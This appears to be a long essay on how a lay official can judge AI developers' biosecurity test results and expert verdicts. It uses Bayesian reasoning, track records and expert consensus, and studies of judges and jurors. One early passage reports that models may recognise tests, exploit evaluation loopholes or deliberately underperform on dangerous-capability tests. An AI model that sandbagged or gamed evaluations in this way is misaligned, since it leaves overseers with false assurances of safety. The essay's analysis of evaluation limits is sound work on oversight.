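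GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but weak elicitation is still a problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A tester with a small budget may therefore see a weaker model than a user with a large one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. The official's page would have been more accurate, and much less reassuring, if it had said that the model failed "when two interns asked it questions for an afternoon".

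Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model can do at least a certain amount, but not that it can do no more. They think that failing to find a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it. Their discussion of misuse suggests a more useful standard, which is that testers must be better at getting dangerous help out of the model than the people who might misuse it, even if they don't find everything it could do. A team of virologists could probably outdo a lone amateur but could not be sure of outdoing a state weapons programme. The same test can therefore be sensitive to one threat but not another, so the official needs to know which threat the company had in mind.

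A test is also less sensitive when its tasks are unlike the real ones. The Virology Capabilities Test, which several developers use, covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on the model Beam, explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's testers also dropped 172 of the 279 questions because they required images, leaving 107. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for a text-only version with 101 questions. Two developers can therefore use the same named test but ask different numbers of questions, and neither version tests whether a model can interpret a photograph of an experiment.

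Some researchers have tried to make their tests closer to real laboratory work. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote questions about physical steps that people usually learn by doing, such as how to homogenise tissue. The questions came from protocols that were not online and that OpenAI's experts had carried out themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) allowed 13 hours for one long virology exercise, though all of its tasks were on a computer.

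*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a laboratory trial of AI help for novices, reports a gap between models' benchmark performance and their usefulness to novices at the bench. Written tests may therefore overstate how dangerous a model is in a novice's hands. But the trial could also miss dangers. It did not ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, it simplified some tasks, and it had people do the steps separately instead of as one project. If a model helps mostly with planning and connecting the steps, the trial would not have detected that help. The researchers warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

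A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might deliberately do badly on, say, a hacking test. More effort by the testers would not necessarily solve this, because the model would be working against them.

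However, recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, separates whether a model detects a test from whether its safety behaviour changes as a result. It also examines whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to the test's format. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in different ways, with different effects on what they do. A model that takes a request to be a test of its capabilities tends to comply, which could make it look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. An official who hears that a model "knew it was being tested" therefore cannot apply a standard discount to the result, because the effect depends on what the model did with that knowledge.

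### Should a lay reader ignore the result?

In the invented example, a test result is useful even to an official who cannot judge the test's sensitivity. The official did not know whether virologists or interns had run the test, but the pass still lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 10.6%. An official who ignored the result would keep an estimate almost twice as high as their own information supports.

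The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is often false, as Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. People sometimes use it to defend ignoring such results, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said it in 2002 about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But if bears usually leave tracks in the snow, then looking around a cabin and finding none is evidence that no bear has been there. Someone who never looked outside has learned nothing about bears, and neither has someone staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, since there would be none to see either way.

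Passing a test is evidence of safety only if dangerous models are more likely to fail it than safe ones. In the invented example, 5% of safe models fail, so a pass is some evidence of safety if more than 5% of dangerous models fail. If dangerous models hid their abilities so well that they failed less often than safe ones, a pass would be slight evidence of danger.

The objection is right about a reader who has no basis for estimating sensitivity. For that reader, sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the chance of danger could be anywhere from 20.8% down to zero. Treating every sensitivity as equally likely gives 11.6%, but that number comes from the assumption, not from knowledge of the test. The reader is in much the same position as the father who sees spots and has never heard of Koplik. Strevens argues that in science, agreeing on the direction in which a null result should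 change belief is worthless without some agreement on the size of the change, because nobody can then tell whether the thing is absent or the search was too short.

Few officials know so little. They know that the test was an attempt to find a danger, and they can learn who ran it and how long it took. They also don't need an exact figure. An official with good reason to think that the test catches at least 60% of dangerous models could conclude that at most 80 of the 200 would pass, and that the chance of danger is at most 9.5%. Whether that is low enough for a release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

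An official with no technical training can look for such reasons by asking whether the test has ever failed a model. If it never has, the company has less evidence that it can. Tests elsewhere in the industry do sometimes produce unwelcome results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This gives the official some reason to think that AI companies' tests are not mere formalities, but it is only weak evidence about this company's test. The official would learn more by asking the company which models have failed its test and what those models did.

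## When can an expert's verdict stand in for the evidence?

The official takes the company's answers to a government virologist. The virologist spends two days reading the files, then says that the tests were good and that she thinks the model is safe. The official still can't interpret the tests, but now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about other evidence or about someone's ability to judge it.

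### Evidence of evidence

Kelly illustrates the idea with a weather forecast. A meteorologist studies a set of readings and predicts rain. Someone who couldn't interpret the readings, even with a full copy of them, still has good reason to take an umbrella, because the forecast is evidence that the readings indicate rain. The forecast gives the meteorologist herself no further evidence, because she based it on the readings and would be counting them twice. An expert's verdict is therefore most useful to the people least able to interpret the data.

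Richard Feldman, one of the two evidentialists discussed earlier, summarized the general principle as "evidence of evidence is evidence." It means that if the official has evidence that there is evidence for a claim, then the official has evidence for the claim. Relying on experts seems to depend on this principle, but Branden Fitelson showed in 2012 that it is false on one natural reading.

In his counterexample, someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack of 52, and you learn that it is black. This doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Being the ace of spades would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace, so you have evidence for something that would itself be evidence for an ace. But the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13 (4 in 52 before, 2 in 26 now), because learning the colour doubled the chance of each black ace and ruled out the two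 red ones.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the principle. William Roche (2014) showed that it holds if the second piece of evidence "screens off" the first, meaning that once you know whether the second is true, learning the first doesn't change the probability of the claim. The card example fails this condition. If you knew that the card was not the ace of spades, the chance of an ace would be 3 in 51, or 5.9%, and learning that it was black would lower that to 1 in 25, or 4%. Eyal Tal and Juan Comesaña (2017) instead require that the first piece of evidence not defeat the support the second gives the claim. Philosophers still disagree about which condition is right.

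The official could face a case like the card if the company announces that it has paid leading virologists for a six-month study of the model. The announcement makes it more likely that strong evidence of safety exists, because only a long study could produce such evidence. But if companies mainly pay for long studies when a model's early answers have alarmed them, the announcement is no reason to think this model is safe, and may be a reason to think it isn't. The government virologist's verdict is better evidence because she has read the results and says whether they suggest the model is safe.

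An expert's verdict covers only what she knew when she gave it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser to whom one defers completely a "guru". Roughly, one should believe what one expects the guru would believe if she also had one's extra evidence. Suppose an official consulting a virologist has read that some models recognise tests and hide what they can do. If the virologist hasn't heard this, the official should tell her and ask again before adopting her view.

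### How much a verdict is worth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a simple model of this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is reliable, meaning that it knows the truth and tells it, with probability r. Otherwise it says "safe" with probability a, whatever the truth is.

There are two ways for a safe model to get the verdict "safe". The source may be reliable, or may be unreliable and happen to say it. A dangerous model can get that verdict only from an unreliable source. The likelihood ratio of "safe" is therefore

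[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a].

The next table uses r = 0.6, chosen only for illustration, and the same 20% starting chance of danger as the earlier examples. One source is a person who, when unreliable, is equally likely to say "safe" or "dangerous". The other leans strongly towards "safe".

| | No leaning (a = 0.5) | Leans towards "safe" (a = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "safe" | 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 | 0.98 ÷ 0.38 = 2.6 |
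| Chance of danger after "safe" | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of "dangerous" | 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 | 0.62 ÷ 0.02 = 31 |
| Chance of danger after "dangerous" | 50% | 89% |

An expert's leaning toward "safe" makes a verdict of "safe" less informative and a verdict of "dangerous" much more informative. An expert whose unreliable verdicts are "safe" 95% of the time will seldom call a safe model dangerous. If that expert does say "dangerous", by far the most likely explanation is that the model is dangerous.

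Statements against interest carry extra weight because people seldom make them unless they believe them. For this reason, US federal courts admit some such statements second-hand when the speaker cannot testify. If the company's own safety team had written that the model could help a novice, the official should take that more seriously than the same claim from a rival firm.

Decision-makers can't always easily tell which statements go against the speaker's interest. A company may gain from calling its model dangerous, since buyers may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". A researcher who has built a career on warning about AI would embarrass herself by calling a model safe, so her reassurance would be stronger evidence than her warning.

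The official also learns about the source from its verdict. If the leaning source says "safe", the chance that it is reliable falls from 60% to 56%, because an unreliable source would nearly always say that. A verdict of "dangerous" raises the chance to 86%. A developer that has once published an unwelcome result about its own model has therefore earned some trust for its later reports, at least until its staff or incentives change.

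The official cannot look up r and a, but the formula shows what to find out about an expert, namely how likely she is to know the answer and say it, and what she would say if she didn't know. It also shows that a leaning doesn't necessarily make a source's verdict useless. If r were 0.9, "safe" from the leaning source would have a ratio of about 10, which is higher than the 4 from the source with no leaning and r = 0.6.

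### What a lay reader can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't use their own opinions on the subject, since they either have none or rightly don't trust them. Goldman lists five other sources of evidence. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks a related question about citizens who have to judge public policies that depend on science they cannot assess. She tells them to look at the experts' expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility (roughly, answering to other people's criticism), and at whether trustworthy experts agree.

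| What to look at | Who proposes it | What the lay reader must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Goldman, Anderson | Whether each expert answers the other's objections |
| Agreement among other experts | Goldman, Anderson | How many agree, and whether they reached their views separately |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Goldman, Anderson | Degrees, publications and standing, and whether the people who conferred them are competent |
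| Interests and biases | Goldman, Anderson | Who pays the expert, and what she gains from each answer |
| Track record | Goldman | What she predicted, and whether it came true |
| Honesty | Anderson | Past fabrication, plagiarism or misrepresentation of opponents |
| Openness to criticism | Anderson | Whether she submits work to peer review and shares her data |

Goldman explains how an argument can help someone who can't follow it. Most statements in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert has a rebuttal for everything her opponent says, while the opponent never answers hers. The best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. Anderson gives the example of a person who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist replies with a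 list of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a person can be coached to respond confidently to every objection without having any real response, and that listeners who cannot judge the content wouldn't notice. Goldman himself warns that quick, smooth answers can come from a well-prepared witness as easily as from a knowledgeable one. The official can avoid part of this problem by asking both experts to answer each other in writing, with a fortnight for each reply, so that neither gains much from being quick or charming. An expert who still ignores the main objection has probably given the official a reason to doubt them, though one who answers it may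 only be a good writer.

Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson's scale runs from laypersons to scientists in other fields, then active researchers in the field, and finally its leaders. But both sides of a long dispute may have excellent credentials. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of people spreading doubt about established science. Even a distinguished virologist is also partly a layperson about AI tests, and may rank high on Anderson's scale for only half of the official's question. The official may need two advisers, and should ask them both which parts of the report they aren't qualified to judge.

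An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to discover about them. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. The study concerned economic analyses, not safety tests, and the gap could arise partly because companies chose to sponsor studies of their better drugs. Even so, the official would learn little from another favourable company-sponsored report but more from an unfavourable one, as the formula predicts.

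Guerrero thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to this problem. In what he calls strategic expertise contexts, both sides know that one of them is the expert, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. Patients, clients, shoppers and voters are often in this position, and so is the official reading the company's letter. Guerrero argues that laypeople in these contexts aren't entitled to believe the expert by default. Many accounts of testimony conclude that people may generally believe what others tell them, but those accounts start from a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to lie. Even when the expert knows the truth and tells it, a layperson who simply accepts her word could easily have believed something false in a similar case, and so, on a widely held view, doesn't know that what she said is true.

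He separates four things the layperson may need to find out:

1. Is this person an expert on the subject?
2. Is she more of an expert than the person who disagrees with her?
3. Does she believe that what she says is the truest thing she can say?
4. Is this particular statement likely to be accurate?

An expert's credentials mostly help an official answer just one of the four questions, whether she is an expert and how much of one. The company's head of biology may be the best virologist in the country and still word her verdict to leave out what worries her. She may also be sincere but biased without knowing it.

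A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman suggests that a research community might exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, especially when it speaks to outsiders. Asking another member of the community wouldn't reveal this. The official could ask someone from a neighbouring field, such as a statistician, but that person would know less about the subject.

### Track records

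Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims without sharing her expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be plain to everybody later. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could not have worked out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. They can also give some credit to the people she trains.

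Safety experts are harder to check than astronomers. Levy points out that a driver whose new brakes work well has evidence that the mechanic can fit brakes, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the virologist has approved ten models and no disaster followed, the official can't tell whether the models were safe or the virologist was lucky, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years. In the invented example, where 20% of models are dangerous, someone who called every model safe without looking would be right 80% of the time.

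The official should therefore ask about predictions that an adviser could easily have got wrong. For example, has she correctly predicted what a model would be able to do in the next round of tests, or warned about a fault that a developer later confirmed? It would be hard to build such a record by always saying "safe".

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that relying on track records can mislead a community even when everyone can see everyone else's full record. Its agents try to estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, with varying amounts of error. They also take into account the average opinion of the agents who have best predicted the tosses so far.

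Huang compared this with a version in which the agents tracked who was doing well but formed their opinions from their own tosses alone. She averaged the results of each simulation over 600 runs of 100 rounds. Listening to the agents with the best records made the community less accurate on average. It also weakened the link between an agent's recognition and its accuracy.

Early on, some agents had good records through luck, and their errors spread as others adopted their opinions. The agents' opinions then became so alike that no one could tell any longer from their records who was better. Accuracy improved greatly when the agents waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, but only a little when half of them chose their informants at random.

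The simulation is very simple, and it represents scientists who learn from one another, not officials who only read the results. Huang also discusses other researchers' model, in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and the results are more encouraging. But an official who trusts the most admired scientist in a field relies on that field's judgement of its members, and in Huang's simulation that judgement became worse. Testing AI models for biological dangers is a new field, so few people in it can have long records. An official might reasonably give more weight to an adviser with 30 recorded predictions than to one who became famous for a single correct warning.

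### Counting experts

Asking more experts seems an obvious way to deal with doubts about any one of them. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. Let X and Y be two experts who both say "safe". The likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X's verdict multiplied by

If expert X has already said that a model is safe, the weight a decision-maker should give to expert Y's agreement depends on how much more likely Y would be to agree if the model were safe than if it were dangerous. This is the ratio P(Y says safe | X says safe, and the model is safe) / P(Y says safe | X says safe, but the model is dangerous). If Y would be equally likely to agree with X in both cases, the ratio is 1 and Y's verdict adds no evidence of safety.

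If Y believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

In the next table, X is the source from the earlier example that has no leaning. Its verdict of "safe" has a ratio of 4. Four different colleagues might agree with X.

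| How Y reaches a verdict | Y agrees if the model is safe | Y agrees if it is dangerous | Ratio for the pair | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately, and as well as X | 80% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1.5% |
| Copies X half the time, otherwise judges separately | 90% | 60% | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 4.0% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5.9% |
| Checks whether X is reliable, and copies X only if satisfied | 75% | 30% | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 2.4% |

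The last row assumes that Y is satisfied with 90% of reliable experts and 30% of unreliable ones. Although Y never looks at the model, Y's agreement more than halves the chance of danger because it is evidence that X is reliable.

This kind of case matters for a dispute between Goldman and Coady. In *When experts disagree* (2007), Coady agrees that it's often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side, but holds that an opinion can add something even when it isn't independent. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing: a leader whose followers believe everything he says, and a rumour repeated by many people with no access to the facts. Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

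Jennifer Lackey has also argued that dependent opinions can count. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her reasoning with a logic exam in which Beth and Chad give one answer and Anna gives another. If Chad copied Beth's answer after considering whether she was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is, and so some evidence for her answer, even though the disagreement seems to be one against one.

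Goldman's algebra still holds, because the careful copier in the table is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, and so isn't a non-discriminating reflector. But Coady and Lackey seem to be right that the official can't dismiss an opinion just because its holder got it from someone else. The official has to know whether the holder would have noticed if the source were unreliable.

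Coady uses economic research on information cascades to explain what is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what the people before them chose. For example, regulators in two countries might approve a model. A third regulator finds the test results slightly worrying but reasons that the first two probably knew what they were doing, and approves it too. The fourth sees three approvals and does the same. Each decision is sensible, but ten approvals reached this way provide hardly more information than the first two.

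Barnett disagrees with Lackey and proposes a test that doesn't require tracing who copied whom. He argues that another opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. He imagines that Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people judge it from their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker who knows all this should think the two equally likely. This is because once one of the millions has spoken, the onlooker knows what the rest will say, even though they haven't copied one another.

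When experts share only some of their evidence, a second opinion can still add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two specialists who separately read the same new book and are persuaded by it. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the conclusion than one who hears from only one, because each specialist has used her own expertise to judge the book. Similarly, a second virologist who reads the same company files might notice a mistake that the first one missed. But neither could notice that the company had left a test out of the files.

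When experts are divided, the larger group may be the less persuasive one. Suppose three experts say "safe" and two say "dangerous", and each verdict alone would have a ratio of 4 in its own direction. If all five judged separately, two of the verdicts on each side would cancel, leaving a ratio of 4 in favour of safety and a 5.9% chance of danger. If the three had all relied on one benchmark that settled their answer in advance, they would count as one expert. The two others would then outweigh them, and the chance of danger would be 50%. The official should ask each expert how she reached her view before counting anybody. (Evaluators of AI models may also depend on the same developer for access.)

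### Whether the checks need an expert too

Anderson claims that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply her criteria, and demonstrates this with human-caused global warming. That is a favourable example, because climate scientists have studied the question for decades and scientific academies have published statements on it. We would need experiments to know how well people judge experts in practice, but there are reasons to expect difficulty. Schools don't usually teach people to detect fabricated data or to tell a serious journal from a poor one. Someone looking for a consensus would have to find reviews of the research, which may not exist for a new question, and decide how many agreeing experts are enough.

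Ghana's parliament faced such a question in 2015. Researchers planned to test two Ebola vaccines in Ghana, which had recorded no cases, although the disease had killed people elsewhere in West Africa. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include eminent scientists, objected that one trial was unsafe and worried that it would include children. Newspapers accused the authorities of keeping the public in the dark, and rumours circulated that the trials would spread the disease. Parliament suspended the trials. It allowed them about five months later, but they had lost momentum and never took place.

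Anderson's scale of expertise would not have settled this for the members of parliament. Both bodies had relevant experts but spoke as institutions, so the members could not compare individual scientists' degrees and publications. The authority was legally responsible for vetting trials, which is some reason to trust it but doesn't prove that it vetted them well. The members could have asked both bodies to name the people who had assessed the trial and to specify which safeguard the bodies disagreed about. This would have taken a few days and required no knowledge of vaccines.

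Experts could make such checks easier by attaching their qualifications, funding and past predictions to their advice, and by saying whether others in the field agree. The layperson would then have to verify a few statements instead of searching for them. Someone would still need to verify them because an expert could lie.

Levy accepts that Goldman's signs distinguish good experts from bad ones, and that people use them. But he thinks a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust can't apply the signs without the expertise they were supposed to replace, so the problem isn't only a lack of time or schooling.

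He uses independence as an example. People who deny climate change often accuse climate scientists of groupthink. To reply that the scientists are independent enough, one has to know how much they should rely on one another. Scientists rely on one another constantly, like the physicists in Hardwig's example, and the right amount differs from field to field, so only someone who knows the field can tell when it is too much. Funding raises the same difficulty. Scientists who accept the consensus also depend on grants and want prestige, and it takes some knowledge of how research works to see why that is less corrupting than money from an oil company.

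Levy compares the novice who tries to settle such questions with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and he sees no reason to expect novices to do better. In his view, people use credentials and consensus to extend trust they already have. A person who trusts the major universities will trust a professor at one of them, and someone who trusts a fringe institute will trust its director by the same reasoning. Checking credentials more carefully won't help the second person. Levy would therefore stop looking for rules that novices can use to choose between experts and work on their surroundings instead, for example by getting widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims.

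Levy seems to be right about long-running disputes in which a well-funded side has learned to imitate every sign of expertise. As he says, if a sign could easily have settled such a dispute, people would have used it already. An official at a ministry is usually better off than the novice he describes. The dispute may be only weeks old, and perhaps nobody has had time to build a rival academy. The official can also choose the adviser, rule out anyone the company has paid, and require written answers, none of which a newspaper reader can do. Levy also allows that reminders to check funding or credentials sometimes help people who already trust the right institutions.

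Levy's argument is still a reason for officials not to treat the table of signs as a scoring system. An expert could pass every check and be wrong. The checks are more useful for finding reasons not to rely on someone, for instance that she holds shares in the company or has never worked on the subject. An official who has turned down two advisers for such reasons is modestly better off, but still has to trust the third. Ministers and legislators also have some power to improve the surroundings, as Levy wants, because they can set up and fund the institutions that others will trust.

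### Asking what the expert community believes

Judges face this problem whenever two sides in a lawsuit bring experts who contradict each other. After a 1923 decision called *Frye*, many American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider several factors, including general acceptance and peer review, when deciding whether testimony was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Most judges have no scientific training, so under *Daubert* they must assess methods they may not understand.

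Edward Cheng, an American law professor, argues in *The Consensus Rule* (2022) that a court should ask, for example, "Does the relevant expert community believe that this chemical causes cancer?" instead of "Does this chemical cause cancer?" Expert witnesses would report what their field thinks, and judges and jurors would decide only whether they had reported it correctly.

Laypeople are much better equipped to judge what a field believes than to judge the science itself. Surveys, textbooks and statements by professional bodies are evidence of this, and jurors are used to deciding what people believe. A party also gains little by hiring the one scientist in a hundred who will say what it wants, because that scientist would have to persuade the court that the other 99 agree.

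The court would still have to decide who belongs to the community. Goldman would not want a novice to trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on a few leaders. A judge who asked only the creationists would find a firm consensus. Levy would add that choosing the community takes knowledge of the field. Some choices are easy, but for a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, the court might turn to virologists, machine learning researchers or security specialists, and they might disagree. The whole field may also be wrong, and a court following Cheng's rule would then be wrong too. Cheng can answer that judges who overruled the experts would be wrong more often.

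The official can't apply the rule directly, because the expert community has no opinion about an unreleased model that hardly anyone outside the company has seen, but it may have one about the method used to test it. The official could ask a virologist whether most specialists would accept a test like this one as good evidence that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, then check her answer with a few of her colleagues. If most would not accept the test, the company's result should carry little weight, however confident its own experts are.

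Often there will be no consensus on the method either. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until one forms, and Hardwig gives similar advice, but the official still has to make a decision.

The official can still find out what the experts disagree about. They may agree that the model can provide a lot of virology knowledge and disagree only about whether a novice could use it in a laboratory. If so, the official should ask each side what test result would change its mind, and whether the company could run that test before release. If the experts disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, the official can decide that without them.

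If experts still disagree about the facts, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. A company that must show its model is safe hasn't yet done so while the field is divided, but the same disagreement lets the release go ahead if the ministry has to show that the model is dangerous. A legislature that chooses between these rules is therefore deciding in advance what will happen when experts can't agree.

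## How well do non-experts judge evidence and experts?

Goldman's and Anderson's signs can help the official only if people without training can use them. Most of the research on this is about American courts, where judges and jurors must decide between experts they can't check. Psychologists can show many people the same invented trial and vary one detail, such as a flaw in the expert's study. Fewer researchers have tested civil servants, politicians, and people who judge debates between AI models.

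### Judges who have to screen science

*Daubert*, the decision that made federal judges screen scientific testimony, came from a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug that the plaintiffs' mothers had taken during pregnancy. The plaintiffs said that it had caused their birth defects. Under the decision, a judge has to make a preliminary assessment of whether the reasoning and method behind the testimony are scientifically valid, and whether they apply to the facts of the case. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) lists what the judge may consider:

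1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether there are standards for how people carry it out
5. whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

These would also be sensible questions about the company's biology test. The third covers sensitivity, because missing a dangerous model is an error. The first draws on falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "Novices do no better with this model than with the internet" is falsifiable, but "The model is safe when people use it responsibly" is hardly falsifiable, because the company could blame any harm on irresponsible use.

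A judge can use these questions only if they understand them. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. When the judges described how they would apply the *Daubert* factors, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% a sufficient understanding of error rates. Some of the others may have been able to recognise a bad error rate without being able to explain the concept. But few asked the interviewers for a definition, which suggests that many didn't realise they lacked this understanding. In a 1994 survey of judges in three states by Shuman, Whitaker and Champagne, nearly 80% said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. Judges can appoint a scientific adviser, but they have no reason to if they feel comfortable with the testimony.

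More recent surveys come from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. CSAFE (2025) describes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states. All had attended programmes at a national college for judges, so they may have had more training than most. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) reports that judges on average underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did.

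Surveys of what judges can explain don't show whether they notice a bad study, but an experiment can. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges a short description of a lawsuit over a hostile workplace and of the research that the plaintiff's expert wanted to present. Each judge read one version of the research, which was either valid or had one of three flaws. The researchers also varied whether it had passed peer review.

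| Version of the study | What was wrong with it | Judges who would admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nothing | 17% |
| No control group | There was nobody to compare the participants with | 11% |
| Confound | The groups differed in a second way that could explain the result | 17% |
| Possible experimenter bias | The researchers' expectations could have affected the result | 24% |

The differences between these percentages were no larger than chance could explain, and peer review made no difference either. The judges would have excluded the valid study five times out of six, but they would have excluded the flawed ones about as often. Because a judge was about as likely to admit a confounded study as a valid one, the likelihood ratio was about 1, and admission gave the jury no evidence that a study was free of confounds.

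The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's study had only a written summary and no lawyer to point out the flaws, as the other side's lawyer should in a real case. But when the two researchers later gave attorneys a similar task, a missing control group did not affect whether the attorneys would ask the court to exclude the testimony.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how law and science interact, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* (Jasanoff, 2007), she argues that judges can't apply fixed criteria of good science before the two sides have argued about the method. The Supreme Court warned that its factors were not a definitive checklist, but she reports that judges have used them very much like one. She would rather see the experts confront each other. American courts admitted DNA evidence in hundreds of cases, on the assurance that it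 was nearly infallible, before one court refused it. In that case, experts for both sides held an impromptu scientific debate and uncovered major flaws in how the laboratory had produced the evidence.

Her example also shows the weakness of the remedy. Prosecutors could introduce the evidence hundreds of times because, as she says, they had more power and resources than the defendants. Confrontation works only if the other side can afford someone who can find the flaw. The official's company has a staff of biologists, and nobody is paying anyone to oppose it.

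Screening can also do harm if other people rely on it. *The Gatekeeper Effect* found that people were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when it was presented as part of a trial than when the same evidence was presented outside a courtroom context. Telling them that a judge had reviewed the evidence had no further effect, apparently because they had already assumed so. An official may likewise assume that someone competent has already reviewed a page that reaches a ministry.

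### What jurors do when they can't follow

The best-known experiment on jurors and credentials is *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996). The researchers showed 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, a one-hour video of an invented trial in which a worker said that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His expert was a professor who had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and fewer articles. This expert testified either in plain language ("liver disease") or in jargon ("hepatomegaly"). The company's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in jargon.

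| Worker's expert | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was full of jargon, the more distinguished expert was much more persuasive than the less distinguished one. When it was in plain language, he was slightly less persuasive, though that difference could easily be chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors judge the content of testimony when they can follow it and rely on the expert's credentials when they can't.

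The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It reports a probability of 0.001 for the gap between 91% and 64% if credentials made no difference. But the groups had only 12 and 16 people, so the percentages correspond to about 11 and 10 votes for the worker. The test the paper names gives about 0.09 for those numbers, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eleven. The estimates of the cause show the same pattern more clearly, so the effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The jurors also heard no cross-examination and did not discuss the case with one another.

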